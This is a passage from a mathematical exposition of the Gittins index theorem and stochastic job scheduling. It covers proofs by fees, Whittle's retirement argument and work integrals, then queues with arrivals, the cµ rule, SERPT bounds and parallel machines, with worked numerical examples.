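4. The index policy does exactly this, and it breaks even. Between phases, every job's fee equals its index, so the job with the highest index also has the highest fee. During a phase, the index of the job in service stays at or above its fee, and no other job's index exceeds that fee. The worker therefore has no reason to leave until the phase ends.

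Putting the steps together, for any policy,

its reward ≤ its fees ≤ the index policy's fees = the index policy's reward,

where all four are expected discounted totals. Even a worker who could see every job's course in advance could not collect more in fees than the index policy does. Such a worker could still earn more in rewards, because the fees are fair only to someone who doesn't know what will happen.

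### Jobs A and B with fees

At β = 0.8, A's fee is 3 for the first hour. If A is unfinished after that, its fee falls to 0.30 for the other eight hours. B's fee is 1.04 for all four hours, even though its index rises to 6 by the last hour.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected fees |
|---|---|---|
| A for one hour, then B, then the rest of A | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| A to the end, then B | 3.95 | 3.95 |
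| B to the end, then A | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| B for two hours, A for one, the rest of B, the rest of A | 3.67 | 3.97 |

The two fixed orders break even because they never leave a job in the middle of a phase. They are worse than the index policy only because a high fee comes after a lower one. In the last row, the worker leaves B halfway through its only phase, when B's index is above its fee, and so pays 0.30 more in fees than they earn.

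Weber also used this idea to prove a new result, that the optimal value is a submodular function of the set of available projects. An extra project therefore adds less value when more projects are already available. At β = 0.8, B alone is worth 2.46, but adding B when A is available raises the total from 2.80 to 4.53, a gain of only 1.73. The two jobs' lists of fees have to share the same hours, so adding one list pushes part of the other later.

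### The time of the k-th completion

When all jobs have equal weight, a version without discounting gives a stronger result. Weber's tutorial, following Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler, presents it as a game of golf with several balls. Each stroke has a cost, and the golfer wants to sink one ball at the lowest total cost. A stroke represents an hour of work on a job, and sinking a ball represents finishing a job.

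This time, the worker pays 1 for every hour and wins a prize on finishing a job. The fair prize is the smallest prize that makes the job worth continuing, and it equals the job's weight divided by its index. When the worker would otherwise quit, the prize rises to the new fair level, and it never falls. A's prize starts at 2 and rises to 8 if the first hour ends without a result. B's prize is always 4. These prizes are the equivalent certain durations from the earlier section on the index.

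A job's final prize is the prize it carries when it finishes. This depends only on how that job itself progresses, and for A it is 2 or 8 with equal chance. No policy makes a profit, so the expected time until the first completion is at least the expected prize won, which is at least the expected value of the smallest final prize. Under the index policy, all three are equal. For A and B, the smallest final prize is 2 if A is short and 4 if A is long, an average of 3. The first completion under the index policy comes at hour 1 or hour 5, which also averages 3 hours.

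Now let the worker continue until k jobs are finished, collecting k prizes. The worker still cannot expect a profit, and the total prize is at least the sum of the k smallest final prizes. When a job is finished under the index policy, every unfinished job's current prize is at least as high, and prizes never fall. Jobs are therefore finished in increasing order of final prize, and the worker collects the k smallest. Hence the policy minimises the expected time of the k-th completion for every k, which Scully and Terenin prove by dynamic programming. Adding these times over all k gives the sum of the completion times, so the policy minimises the expected sum too.

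Job C, from the earlier section, has a final prize of 4.67 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise. With all three jobs waiting, the formula gives:

| Completion | Index policy | Fixed order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Second | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| Third | 15.8 hours | 15.8 hours |

With a weight of 6 for each job, the expected costs are 160.8 and 172.8.

The result concerns expected times, not the chance of meeting a deadline. With jobs A and B, the index policy has only a 50% chance of finishing a job by hour 4, while starting with B guarantees finishing one by then.

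### Unequal weights

If the weights differ, the index policy can delay the first completion. Suppose B's weight is 15 instead of 6, which raises its index to 3.75, above A's 3, so B goes first. The first completion then comes at hour 4, whereas trying A for an hour first would bring it after 3 hours on average. But serving B first has the lower expected cost, 114 rather than 117. The result for unequal weights therefore needs another argument, which derives it from the discounted theorem by letting the discount rate go to zero.

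Suppose each job has finitely many possible durations, all whole numbers of hours. As the discount rate α goes to zero, each discounted index approaches the undiscounted one. Because there are finitely many indices, their order stays the same for all α below some positive rate. A single policy π is therefore optimal for every sufficiently small α. When two undiscounted indices differ, π serves the job with the higher one.

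Suppose another policy had an expected weighted sum of completion times lower than that of π by an amount d. By the bound in the first section, it would also have a higher discounted reward than π at every rate below 2d / (W · E[T²]), where W is the total weight and T is the total duration. But π is optimal at small rates, so no such policy exists, and π minimises the expected weighted sum of completion times.

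When two undiscounted indices are equal, the worker can put either job first, because raising one job's weight slightly breaks the tie in its favour and changes every policy's cost only slightly. For instance, if B's weight is 12, both jobs have an index of 3, and the expected cost is 102 whether the worker starts with B or with an hour on A.

### Whittle's retirement argument

In 1980, Peter Whittle published what Scully and Terenin call the first dynamic-programming proof of the theorem. In his proof, the worker can retire at any moment for a lump sum M, the certain alternative described earlier. Frostig and Weiss classify the method as a Lagrangian dual approach, which means it assigns a value to a scarce resource, here the worker's time.

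With only one job, let τ be the time at which the worker retires under the best rule. If M rises by a small amount, the expected value rises by E[β^τ] times that amount, since the worker collects M after τ hours.

With n jobs, the index policy has the worker serve each job until its index is too low to compete with retirement, and then retire. If job i alone would take τᵢ hours to reach that point, the worker retires after τ₁ + … + τₙ hours, in whatever order the policy interleaves the work. Since the jobs are independent,

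E[β^(τ₁ + … + τₙ)] = E[β^τ₁] × … × E[β^τₙ].

The joint value therefore rises with M at a rate equal to the product of the single-job rates. When M is large enough, the worker retires at once and the joint value is M. Integrating this rate downwards from such an M gives the joint value for every smaller M.

At β = 0.8, the break-even lump sums found earlier are 12 for A and 4.16 for B. After an unsuccessful hour on A, A's drops to 1.21.

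| Lump sum M | Work before retiring | Increase in value per unit of M |
|---|---|---|
| Above 12 | None | 1 |
| 4.16 to 12 | A for one hour | 0.8 |
| 1.21 to 4.16 | A for one hour, then all of B | 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.33 |
| Below 1.21 | Both jobs to the end | 0.47 × 0.41 = 0.19 |

The value with no lump sum is 12 minus the total increase between M = 0 and M = 12. That increase is 7.84 × 0.8 + 2.95 × 0.33 + 1.21 × 0.19, or about 7.47, which leaves 4.53, the expected reward of the index policy in the earlier table.

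Weber compared policies without calculating their values. Whittle's formula gives the value of the whole problem, for every possible outside option, from n calculations that each involve one job. To complete the proof, Whittle had to check that no first step improves on this value.

### The dynamic-programming proof

Scully and Terenin base their own proof mainly on Whittle's and give his formula a probabilistic meaning. For each chain they define a surrogate value, the lowest index on its path from the present state until it terminates. If each hour of work earns −1, as when the aim is to finish one job as soon as possible, a chain's surrogate value is minus its final prize. They show that the optimal value of the whole problem is the expected value of the highest surrogate value. In terms of prizes, the shortest possible expected time to the first completion is

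E[min(P₁, …, Pₙ)],

where Pᵢ is the final prize of job i.

To check this, they suppose that the only alternative to job i is a second job certain to take m hours. The shortest expected time to finish one of the two is then E[min(Pᵢ, m)]. For job A and an m between 2 and 8, this is ½ × 2 + ½ × m = 1 + m/2, which matches the direct calculation in an earlier section.

In the full problem, Mᵢ, the smallest final prize among the other jobs, replaces m. It is random but independent of job i. For each possible value m of Mᵢ, working on job i for an hour and then continuing optimally can't beat the optimum, and it matches the optimum if and only if job i's fair prize is at most m. Averaging over Mᵢ gives the same inequality for the full problem. Equality holds only if job i's fair prize is certain to be at most Mᵢ, which means no other job has a higher index.

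This proof therefore also covers the "only if" part of the theorem, and one can use it to calculate the cost of a single wrong step. Suppose the worker spends the first hour on B and then follows the index. B's prize falls to 3, so the expected time to the first completion is

1 + E[min(P_A, 3)] = 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 hours,

half an hour longer than under the index policy. Starting with B is right if A is long, since B's prize of 4 is less than 8. It is wrong if A is short, and the worker can't yet tell which is the case.

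Without discounting, the dynamic-programming equation can have solutions that aren't the value of any policy. Scully and Terenin show that their formula isn't one of these by following the index policy until the process ends and showing that it earns the value the formula gives. They assume, rather than prove, that the standard facts of dynamic programming hold in their setting. With this assumption, their approach works for infinitely many states, and they report that essentially the same construction extends to continuous time.

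*A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gives a simpler proof but assumes finitely many states. Proofs of this kind use induction on the number of states. They show that the state with the highest index should have priority over all others, remove that state, and repeat the argument for the rest. Each step of a job may take a random amount of time, and the method extends to jobs that produce new jobs as the worker serves them.

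Nash and Gittins (1977), in *A hamiltonian approach to optimal stochastic resource allocation*, treated the scheduling of jobs with random durations as an optimal control problem. In certain cases, they used Pontryagin's maximum principle to find the best schedule. The principle is a condition that any optimal way of steering a system over time must satisfy.

### Where each assumption enters

- Independence: A pause is equivalent to a random chance of quitting only if the reasons for the pause carry no information about the paused job's future. Otherwise the worker could use results from one job to decide when another is worth more than its fee. Whittle's product of expectations and the averaging over Mᵢ also need independence.
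- Unserved jobs stay as they are: Each job's list of fees must depend only on the work it has received. If jobs changed while waiting, different policies would face different lists, and comparing ways of interleaving them would prove nothing. Whittle's sum τ₁ + … + τₙ would fail for the same reason.
- One server: The proof by fees compares policies that collect one fee per hour. With two servers, a job can still occupy only one of them, so taking the two highest fees now may leave a long job to run alone later.
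- One way to work on each job: If the worker could also choose how to do a job, the best method might depend on what else was waiting, and the job would have no single list of fees. Scully and Terenin note that half of their proof survives. Their formula still gives an upper limit on the value of any policy, but there may be no policy that reaches it. Researchers use this limit to prove that approximate methods come close to the optimum.
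- Free interruptions: Each job's account contains only its own rewards and fees. A cost of switching would belong to a pair of jobs, and the worker might then do better to stay with a job after its index had dropped below another's.
- Exponential discounting or linear costs: A pause must reduce all the later profits from a job by the same factor, or, without discounting, leave them unchanged. Under other forms of discounting, a pause could change how much the later hours of a job count relative to the earlier ones, and a fair bet might no longer be fair after the pause.
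- No new arrivals: The set of fee lists must be complete at the start. If jobs keep arriving, serving a long job also gives others time to appear, and the next section describes the proofs that allow for this.

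## Does the index rule stay optimal when new jobs keep arriving?

The index rule stays optimal if one worker serves all the jobs and new ones arrive at random at a constant average rate. The worker calculates each job's index as before and ignores the jobs still to come.

Queueing theorists call this setting the M/G/1 queue. The M stands for memoryless arrivals (a Poisson process), meaning the chance of an arrival in the next minute is the same whatever has happened so far. The G stands for general, meaning durations can have any distribution, and the 1 is the number of servers. If λ jobs arrive per hour on average, the load is ρ = λE[X], the fraction of time the worker is busy. The load must be below 1, or the backlog grows without limit.

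When new jobs keep arriving, the usual aim is to minimise the mean response time, where a job's response time runs from its arrival to its completion. By Little's law, the mean number of unfinished jobs equals the arrival rate λ times the mean response time, so a policy that minimises one also minimises the other.

The total amount of unfinished work is the same under every policy, as long as the worker never idles while jobs wait. Its mean is λE[X²]/(2(1 − ρ)). If every arriving job is a copy of A and one arrives every 6.25 hours on average, the load is 0.8 and the mean unfinished work is 16.4 hours. A policy can only change how many jobs this work is divided among. Sixteen hours of work could be two long jobs that have each had their first hour, or sixteen short jobs, and the two long jobs are preferable because fewer people are waiting.

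### The theorem and the earlier proofs

Scully and Harchol-Balter (2021), in *The Gittins Policy in the M/G/1 Queue*, gave the first fully general proof that the Gittins policy is optimal here. They use "holding cost" for what an unfinished job costs per hour, which is its weight. The policy minimises the mean total holding cost under these conditions:

- Jobs arrive one at a time or in batches, at the times of a Poisson process, and the load is below 1. Jobs in the same batch may resemble each other, but after arrival each progresses independently.
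- A job's state contains everything the worker knows about it. The state changes only while the worker serves the job, and how it changes depends only on the present state.
- Interruptions are free and lose no work. A job may contain stretches that the worker can't interrupt, but the worker can always leave a new job waiting.
- A job's weight is positive and known. It may change as the job progresses.
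- The policy is non-anticipating.

They also assume that the standard theory of optimal stopping applies to each job on its own. The worker must know the distributions, although *Scheduling jobs with unknown size distribution in a M/G/1 queue* (2026) estimates the index from samples instead.

Since a job's weight may change, its index is now the expected fall in weight divided by the expected time, maximised over rules for when to stop. If the weight stays fixed until the job finishes, the expected fall is the weight times the chance that it finishes before stopping, as in the earlier definition.

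The theorem also covers some weights that the worker doesn't know. A common aim is to minimise mean slowdown, which is response time divided by duration, so that short jobs wait less than long ones. Each job's weight is then 1 divided by its duration. Scully and Harchol-Balter replace the unknown weight with its expected value given the job's age, which doesn't change the mean cost of any non-anticipating policy. A new A then has an index of ½ × 1 = 0.5, and an A that didn't finish in its first hour and has r hours left has an index of (1/9)/r. The worker should interrupt the old job for a new one unless the old job has less than 2/9 of an hour left, about 13 minutes. For mean response time, the threshold is two hours.

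Researchers had long treated the general result as established, usually citing Gittins' 1989 book. His proof, which Aalto and colleagues call "rather obscure", uses the vanishing-discount method from the first section. Scully and Harchol-Balter point out that it requires finitely many job classes and an upper limit on durations, which excludes even jobs with exponentially distributed durations. Proofs by Sevcik (1971) and von Olivier (1972) allow only finitely many possible durations and show only that the Gittins policy is the best index policy, not the best of all policies. Von Olivier had already allowed weights that depend on unknown durations, but he published only in German, and few queueing theorists know his result.

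*The Gittins Policy is Nearly Optimal in the M/G/k* (Scully, Grosof and Harchol-Balter, 2020), a study of queues with several servers, removed most of these restrictions, but only for jobs of equal weight that the worker can interrupt at any point. Scully and Terenin know of no proof for queues that builds directly on their proof for a fixed batch.

### Why the index can ignore future arrivals

In a queue of A's, the worker has to decide when a new job should interrupt an old one. Suppose an A is unfinished after its first hour, so it needs eight more. The worker interrupts it to give each new arrival a trial hour until the old job has r hours left, then finishes the old job without a break. What is the best r?

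A short job waits for any trials ahead of it and for any old job in its last r hours. A long job waits for the whole backlog, whose mean is V, and for the trial hours of jobs that arrive before it reaches its own last r hours. The mean response times are

- 1 + (λ/2 + λr²/4)/(1 − λ) for a short job,
- (V + 9 − r)/(1 − λ) + r for a long one.

Half the jobs are short, so the part of the average that depends on r is

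λ/(1 − λ) · (r²/8 − r/2).

The arrival rate appears only in the factor at the front, so it affects how much the choice matters, but the best r is 2 at every arrival rate. The Gittins index gives the same threshold, because a job certain to need two more hours has the same index as a new A.

We can also find this threshold by comparing the two jobs alone. Interrupting the old job delays it by one hour. Finishing it first delays the new job's trial by r hours, which matters only if the new job is short, so the average delay is r/2. The two delays are equal at r = 2. Later arrivals don't affect the comparison because λ new jobs arrive on average during each hour of work, whichever job the worker is doing, so every job's delay grows in the same proportion.

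If arrivals followed a timetable, the time since the last one would help the worker predict the next, and the best choice could depend on that prediction. *Performance of the Gittins Policy in the G/G/1 and G/G/k* (2023) studies queues whose arrivals need not be Poisson, where the policy may not be optimal. But if durations are known, always serving the job with the shortest remaining time is optimal for any arrival times. Aalto and colleagues note that the results for jobs that the worker should never interrupt, and for identical jobs with falling hazard rates, don't need Poisson arrivals either.

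### The proof: counting jobs by measuring work

The proof relates the number of jobs to amounts of work, which are easier to compare between policies. We set every weight to 1 and describe each job by its rank, the reciprocal of its index. The ranks are the fair prizes from the previous section, which are 2 for a new A, 4 for a new B and 8 for an A after an unsuccessful hour.

For any level r, a job's relevant work is the time the worker would spend on it before it finishes or reaches a rank of at least r. A job whose rank is already r or more has no relevant work.

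| Level r | Expected relevant work of a new A | Relevant work of a new B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Above 8 | 5 | 4 |

Let W(r) be the total relevant work of all the jobs in the system, and N the number of jobs. Then

E[N] = ∫₀^∞ E[W(r)]/r² dr.

Scully (2022), in *A New Toolbox for Scheduling Theory*, calls this identity WINE, for "work integral number equality". It holds because each job contributes exactly 1 to the integral. For B, the contribution is the integral of 4/r² from 4 to infinity, which is 1. For A it is

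∫₂⁸ 1/r² dr + ∫₈^∞ 5/r² dr = 3/8 + 5/8 = 1.

To see why this works for any job, let V(r) be the shortest expected time to finish either the job or an alternative that is certain to take r hours. Under the best rule, V(r) is the job's expected relevant work plus r times the chance of switching to the alternative. That chance is also the slope of V(r), so V(r)/r has slope

−(expected relevant work)/r².

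When r is very small, the worker takes the alternative at once and V(r)/r is 1. When r is very large, V(r) is at most the job's expected remaining time, so V(r)/r is close to 0. V(r)/r therefore falls by a total of 1 as r increases. If jobs have different weights, each job contributes its weight instead of 1.

It is now enough to show that the Gittins policy minimises the mean relevant work at every level r.

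1. The Gittins policy serves jobs with rank below r before any others. Whenever there is relevant work, the worker is therefore reducing it as fast as possible.
2. Relevant work can increase in two ways. New jobs bring some with them, which no policy can prevent. An old job can also become relevant again as the worker serves it. At level 5, for example, an A that has just had an unsuccessful hour has no relevant work, because its rank is 8. After three more hours, its rank has fallen to 5, and its last five hours become relevant all at once.
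3. Under the Gittins policy, a job can become relevant again only when there is no other relevant work, since otherwise the worker would be serving a different job.
4. For any policy that never leaves relevant work waiting while it serves something else, a known result about queues whose server takes breaks gives

   E[W(r)] = c₁ + c₂ · E[relevant work just before a job becomes relevant again].

The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on the policy. The last expectation is zero under the Gittins policy and can't be negative under any other. An exchange argument shows that policies that leave relevant work waiting can't do better.

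Step 4 requires Poisson arrivals. Stretches that the worker can't interrupt add the same average cost under every policy, so they don't affect the comparison.

The identity also limits the harm from small errors in the index. *When Does the Gittins Policy Have Asymptotically Optimal Response Time Tail?* (2021) shows that a policy that approximates the Gittins ranks within a factor of 1 + ε has a mean response time within the same factor of the optimum.

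### Several classes of job: the cµ rule

Suppose jobs belong to classes with different weights and durations. The cµ rule serves the class with the highest product cµ, where c is the holding cost and µ is the completion rate, or 1 divided by the expected duration. This is the reward per expected time rule applied to a queue.

Avrachenkov and colleagues state that the rule is optimal when the worker can't interrupt jobs, whatever the distribution of their durations, and also when the worker can interrupt jobs and durations are exponential. Scully and Harchol-Balter's theorem covers both settings, as well as queues that mix the two kinds of job class.

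Suppose A's and B's have equal weights and each arrive once every ten hours on average, for a load of 0.9. Standard formulas give these mean response times in hours:

| Policy | A | B | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 33.5 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| A's first, without interruptions | 10.7 | 61.0 | 35.9 |
| B's first, without interruptions (cµ) | 52.5 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| B's first, interrupting A's (cµ) | 55.8 | 5.3 | 30.6 |
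| Gittins | 36.3 | 7.0 | 21.7 |

When jobs cannot be interrupted, the cµ rule is the best policy. Putting A first cost 8 per cent more than putting B first when they were the only two jobs. With new jobs arriving, it costs 17 per cent more, because at high load a wrong choice also delays many later jobs.

Allowing the cµ rule to interrupt A jobs has almost no benefit, while the Gittins policy reduces the mean response time by nearly a third. The Gittins policy gives every new A job an early trial hour, so half of the A jobs finish after 1.4 hours on average, while the other half take 71 hours.

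The cµ rule with interruptions ignores progress on the current job. Suppose a B has one hour left when a new job arrives with the same weight and a known duration of three hours. The rule ranks the new job higher, since 6/3 is more than 6/4, so it delays the B by three hours to save the new job a one-hour wait. This problem doesn't arise with exponential jobs, because their expected remaining time never changes.

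### Jobs that return

The cµ rule can be suboptimal in Klimov's queue of returning jobs, even though the worker can't interrupt a visit, because finishing a visit doesn't always finish the job.

Job A has weight 6. Its first visit lasts one hour, and half of all such jobs then return for an eight-hour visit. For the first visit, cµ is 6/1 = 6, but Klimov's index, the expected fall in weight per expected hour, is only (6 − ½ × 6)/1 = 3. If a four-hour job of weight 16 is also waiting, with an index of 4, the cµ rule wrongly serves A first. This delays the other job by an hour, which adds 16 to the total weighted delay, and reduces A's weighted delay by an average of only ½ × 4 × 6 = 12.

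A job's weight may also change when it returns. If a customer can already use the results of the first visit, A's weight might fall from 6 to 2. The first visit then has an index of (6 − ½ × 2)/1 = 5, and A should go first after all. With longer sequences of visits, the index is the best ratio over all plans for when to stop, including those that continue through several classes.

Like the Gittins index, Klimov's index doesn't depend on arrival rates. In 1988, Lai and Ying connected Klimov's model with the multi-armed bandit problem and extended it to interruptible visits with exponential durations.

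### Three simple policies with no guarantee

Many systems use policies that need no calculation. First-come first-served finishes jobs in order of arrival. Least-age-first serves the job that has received the least work, and splits the worker's time equally among tied jobs. Processor sharing splits the worker's time equally among all jobs.

For a queue of A's at load 0.8, the mean response times in hours are:

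| Policy | Short jobs | Long jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come first-served | 17.4 | 25.4 | 21.4 |
| Least-age-first | 1.3 | 127.0 | 64.2 |
| Processor sharing | 5.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| SERPT | 2.3 | 29.3 | 15.8 |
| Monotonic SERPT | 1.1 | 30.2 | 15.7 |
| Gittins | 1.3 | 29.9 | 15.6 |
| Shortest remaining time, with durations known | 1.1 | 27.5 | 14.3 |

Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2020), in *Simple Near-Optimal Scheduling for the M/G/1*, show that each of the first three policies can be worse than the Gittins policy by any factor:

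- First-come first-served has an infinite mean response time if the variance of the durations is infinite, while other policies can still have a finite one.
- Least-age-first does badly when all jobs have the same known duration, because it makes them finish together. It is then worse than first-come first-served by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). For a queue of B's at load 0.9, the means are 220 hours and 22 hours.
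- Processor sharing has a mean response time of E[X]/(1 − ρ) for every distribution. For some Pareto durations, least-age-first has a mean that grows only like the logarithm of 1/(1 − ρ), so the ratio has no limit as the load approaches 1.

### The guarantee for monotonic SERPT

SERPT is simpler to compute than the Gittins policy because it doesn't require searching over stopping ages. But its exact response time is hard to compare with the optimum for all distributions. Scully and colleagues therefore introduced monotonic SERPT, which ranks a job by the longest expected remaining time it has had at any age it has reached, so its priority can fall but never rise.

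In the queue of A's, the three policies differ only in when they stop letting new jobs interrupt a long one. The Gittins policy stops when the long job has two hours left. SERPT stops when it has five hours left, because a new A has an expected duration of five hours. Monotonic SERPT never stops, because a long job keeps the rank of 8 that it had after its first hour. Monotonic SERPT does slightly better than SERPT here, but slightly worse in other queues.

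Scully and colleagues proved that monotonic SERPT's mean response time is at most five times that of the Gittins policy, for any distribution of durations and any load. For loads up to about 0.96, the limit is

4/(1 + √(1 − ρ)),

which is 2.5 at a load of 0.64 and 3 at a load of 8/9.

The proof splits a job's response time into two parts. Its residence time is what the response time would be if the job arrived at an empty system, including any interruptions by later jobs. Its waiting time is the rest. Write Q, R and T for the mean waiting, residence and response times, with subscript M for monotonic SERPT and G for Gittins. The two main inequalities are

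- Q_M ≤ 2Q_G,
- R_M ≤ Q_M + T_G.

Adding the two parts gives T_M ≤ 2Q_M + T_G ≤ 4Q_G + T_G ≤ 5T_G.

The bound also settled whether least-age-first stays within a constant factor of optimal for jobs whose expected remaining time always increases with age. Monotonic SERPT always serves the youngest of these jobs, so it is the same policy as least-age-first. Least-age-first is therefore within a factor of five of optimal for such jobs, though it isn't always optimal.

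The true worst case may be much better than 5. The worst that Scully and colleagues found is a ratio of 2, and they conjecture that this is the limit. In their example, δ is a small number and jobs have three possible durations:

- 1 − δ hours, with probability 1 − δ,
- 1 hour, with probability δ − δ²,
- 1 + 1/δ hours, with probability δ².

A job that is unfinished at age 1 − δ almost always needs only another δ hours, so the Gittins policy finishes it. But the small chance that the job is very long raises its expected remaining time slightly above that of a new job, so monotonic SERPT sets it aside. The ratio approaches 2 as δ shrinks, if the load approaches 1 at a suitable rate. Proving that the ratio never exceeds 2 is hard because each inequality in the existing proof is exact in some queue, so none can be improved in general. But they are exact in different queues, so a better combined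 bound may be possible. *On Resolving Non-Preemptivity in Multitask Scheduling* (2024) proves a factor of 2 in the limit of heavy load for a version with several servers and no interruptions.

*How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (2021) describes finding a general bound for plain SERPT as an open problem. The June 2025 revision of Scully's thesis still gives no bound, though Scully conjectures that some constant factor exists. The evidence so far is numerical. Scully tested 100 randomly generated distributions, each a mixture of four bell curves, at a load of 0.95. In each policy's worst case, mean response time was 7 per cent above the optimum under SERPT, 2.4 times the optimum under first-come first-served and 6.5 times the optimum under least-age-first. Any general bound must be at least 2, because plain SERPT's ratio again reaches 2 in the three-duration example,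 where it makes the same mistake as monotonic SERPT.

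## What happens when several machines share the jobs?

With two or more machines, sorting by reward per expected time can give the wrong order even when every duration is known. The Gittins policy isn't always optimal either, but both rules can come close to the optimum. How close they come depends mainly on how uncertain the durations are and whether the machines can interrupt a job.

In this section, all machines are identical and a job can run on only one machine at a time. If jobs cannot be interrupted, each machine takes the next job on the list when it becomes free.

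### A failure with known durations

Two machines share three jobs, which last 1, 1 and 2 hours and have weights 1, 1 and 2. Each job's ratio of weight to duration is 1, so Smith's rule allows any order.

| Jobs that start first | Short jobs finish at | Long job finishes at | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short jobs | 1 and 1 | 3 | 8 |
| The long job and one short job | 1 and 2 | 2 | 7 |

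If the weight of each short job rises to 1.01, the rule must start both of them first. The total weighted completion time is then 8.02, compared with 7.03 for the other order. When durations are known, a new job's Gittins index is also its ratio of weight to duration, so the Gittins policy chooses the same worse order, even if it can interrupt jobs.

The single-machine proof fails here because a job no longer waits for everything ahead of it on the list. It waits only until some machine is free, so the order also affects how evenly the machines share the work. In this example, starting both short jobs leaves one machine idle from hour 1 to hour 3. When each job's weight equals its duration, von Aspern and colleagues write the cost as

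½ · (sum of squared durations) + ½ · (sum of squared machine loads),

where a machine's load is the total time it works. The first part is 3 in both schedules. The loads are 1 and 3 in the worse schedule and 2 and 2 in the better one, so the second part is 5 or 4.

For known durations, Kawaguchi and Kyan proved in 1986 that Smith's rule gives a weighted sum of completion times at most (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, times the optimum. Some examples with many machines come arbitrarily close to this limit. Jäger and Skutella (2018), in *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling*, worked out the exact limit for each number of machines. For two machines it is 1.183, while the ratio in the example above is 8/7, or about 1.143.

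The limit of 1.207 assumes that all the machines are available from the start. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (von Aspern, Buld and Pinedo, 2026) gives an example in which one machine is available at first and many more arrive later. There is one large job and many small ones, all with almost the same ratio. Smith's rule may run the small jobs on the first machine, although they could have run in parallel on the later machines, and then start the large job far too late. The total weighted completion time then approaches 1.309 times the optimum.

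### When the uncertain job should start first

Random durations cause a second problem, which appears even with equal weights. Suppose two machines have one copy of A and two copies of B, each of weight 6, and can't interrupt them. Two jobs start at once, and the third starts when the first machine becomes free. The durations add up to 13 hours on average, so the expected cost is

6 × (13 + expected start time of the third job).

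SEPT starts both B's first because they have the shorter expected duration. A then starts at hour 4, and the cost is 102. If A and one B start first, the other B starts at hour 1 or hour 4, which averages to hour 2.5, and the cost is 93. On a single machine, a long A would delay every job after it. With two machines, one is free by hour 4 even if A is long, so starting A first keeps the chance of an early finish and avoids most of the risk.

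The Gittins policy also starts A and one B, and if it can interrupt jobs, its expected cost is also 93. But a small change to A shows that the policy can fail with equal weights. Suppose two machines that can interrupt jobs share four identical ones, each lasting 1 hour with probability 0.4 and 9 hours otherwise. Two jobs start, and the chance that exactly one of them finishes after an hour is 48 per cent. The other then needs eight more hours, and two jobs have not yet started.

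A new job with a weight of 6 has an index of 2.4 and the old one has an index of 0.75, so under the Gittins policy both machines run the new jobs. Counted from then, the three remaining completion times add up to 23.48 hours on average. If the machines instead run the old job alongside one new job at a time, the average total is 23.36 hours.

- If both new jobs are long, this alternative saves an hour, because the old job finishes earlier and frees a machine for the last job.
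- If only one is long, it loses half an hour on average, because one of the new jobs starts its trial hour later.
- If both are short, the two policies give the same total.

SERPT makes the same choice as the Gittins policy here. According to Megow and Vredeveld, Coffman and colleagues had already shown that SERPT can fail on two machines even if all jobs have the same distribution with two possible durations.

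### When SEPT is still optimal

Several theorems give conditions under which choosing jobs by shortest expected time still minimises the expected sum of completion times on any number of identical machines. All of them assume that the jobs have independent durations and equal weights.

- Exponential durations: SEPT is optimal whatever the means, and interruptions don't help.
- Stochastically ordered durations: For any two jobs, one must be at least as likely as the other to be finished at any given time after starting. Jäger and Skutella credit Weber, Varaiya and Walrand with the proof that SEPT is then optimal. It applies to machines that can't interrupt jobs. It also covers rewards that fall with completion time along a convex curve, as discounted rewards do. A and B don't meet this condition, as the section on discounting showed.
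- One distribution, different ages: Some jobs may have received work already, and the hazard rate must be monotone. Weber (1982), in *Scheduling jobs with stochastic processing requirements on parallel machines*, proved that the machines should always serve the jobs with the highest hazard rates. To finish the whole batch as early as possible, they should serve those with the lowest.
- Several hazard-rate curves: Each job's hazard rate follows one of several curves, starting from any point on it. The curves must all rise or all fall, and every value on one curve must be below every value on the next. SERPT is then optimal, even if more machines arrive over time.

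The last condition explains why SERPT failed for the mixed and plain jobs in the section on simple sorting rules. The mixed job's falling hazard rate crossed the plain job's constant one.

*The Stochastic Optimality of Sept in Parallel Machine Scheduling* (1994) considers jobs that share a duration distribution but have different ages. It assumes that durations are "increasing in likelihood ratio", which is a stricter condition than an increasing hazard rate. Serving the jobs with the shortest expected remaining time then minimises the chance that the sum of completion times exceeds any given limit, which is a stronger result than minimising the average sum. The same holds for a wider class of cost functions.

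The result about hazard-rate curves also applies to some production lines. In semiconductor manufacturing, a wafer goes through the same series of machines once for each layer. Von Aspern, Buld and Pinedo model this process with a random number of passes and operations that each take one unit of time. They show that any schedule on this line corresponds to a set of schedules on parallel machines with the same total completion times. Under the same hazard-rate condition, priority should therefore go to the job with the fewest expected remaining passes.

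When weights differ, WSEPT is known to be optimal only under much narrower conditions. Kämpke proved that it is optimal for exponential durations if a job with a higher ratio never has a smaller weight. In the example with known durations, the short jobs had the higher ratio but the smaller weight. Without a condition on the weights, the worst-case ratio of WSEPT's expected weighted sum of completion times to the optimum is at least 1.243, even for exponential durations.

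### How far WSEPT can be from the optimum

When machines can't interrupt jobs, researchers have bounded the loss from WSEPT in terms of Δ, an upper limit on the jobs' squared coefficients of variation. Möhring, Schulz and Uetz (1998) proved the first such bound in *Approximation in stochastic scheduling*. The bounds below hold for any number of machines, and the last two formulas apply when Δ is at least 1.

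| Proved by | WSEPT costs at most this multiple of the optimum | Δ = 1 | Δ = 9 | Δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möhring and colleagues | 1 + (1 + Δ)/2 | 2 | 6 | 51.5 |
| Jäger and Skutella | 1 + (1 + Δ)/6 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 17.8 |
| von Aspern and colleagues | 1 + (1 + Δ)/(3 + √(7 + 2Δ)) | 1.33 | 2.25 | 6.8 |

The column for Δ = 1 covers exponential durations, so the true limit for them is between 1.243 and 1.333. When Δ is zero, the last two guarantees both equal Kawaguchi and Kyan's 1.207, while the first gives a weaker 1.5. The newest guarantee, from November 2026, is the first to grow more slowly than Δ, and it is close to √(Δ/2) when Δ is large.

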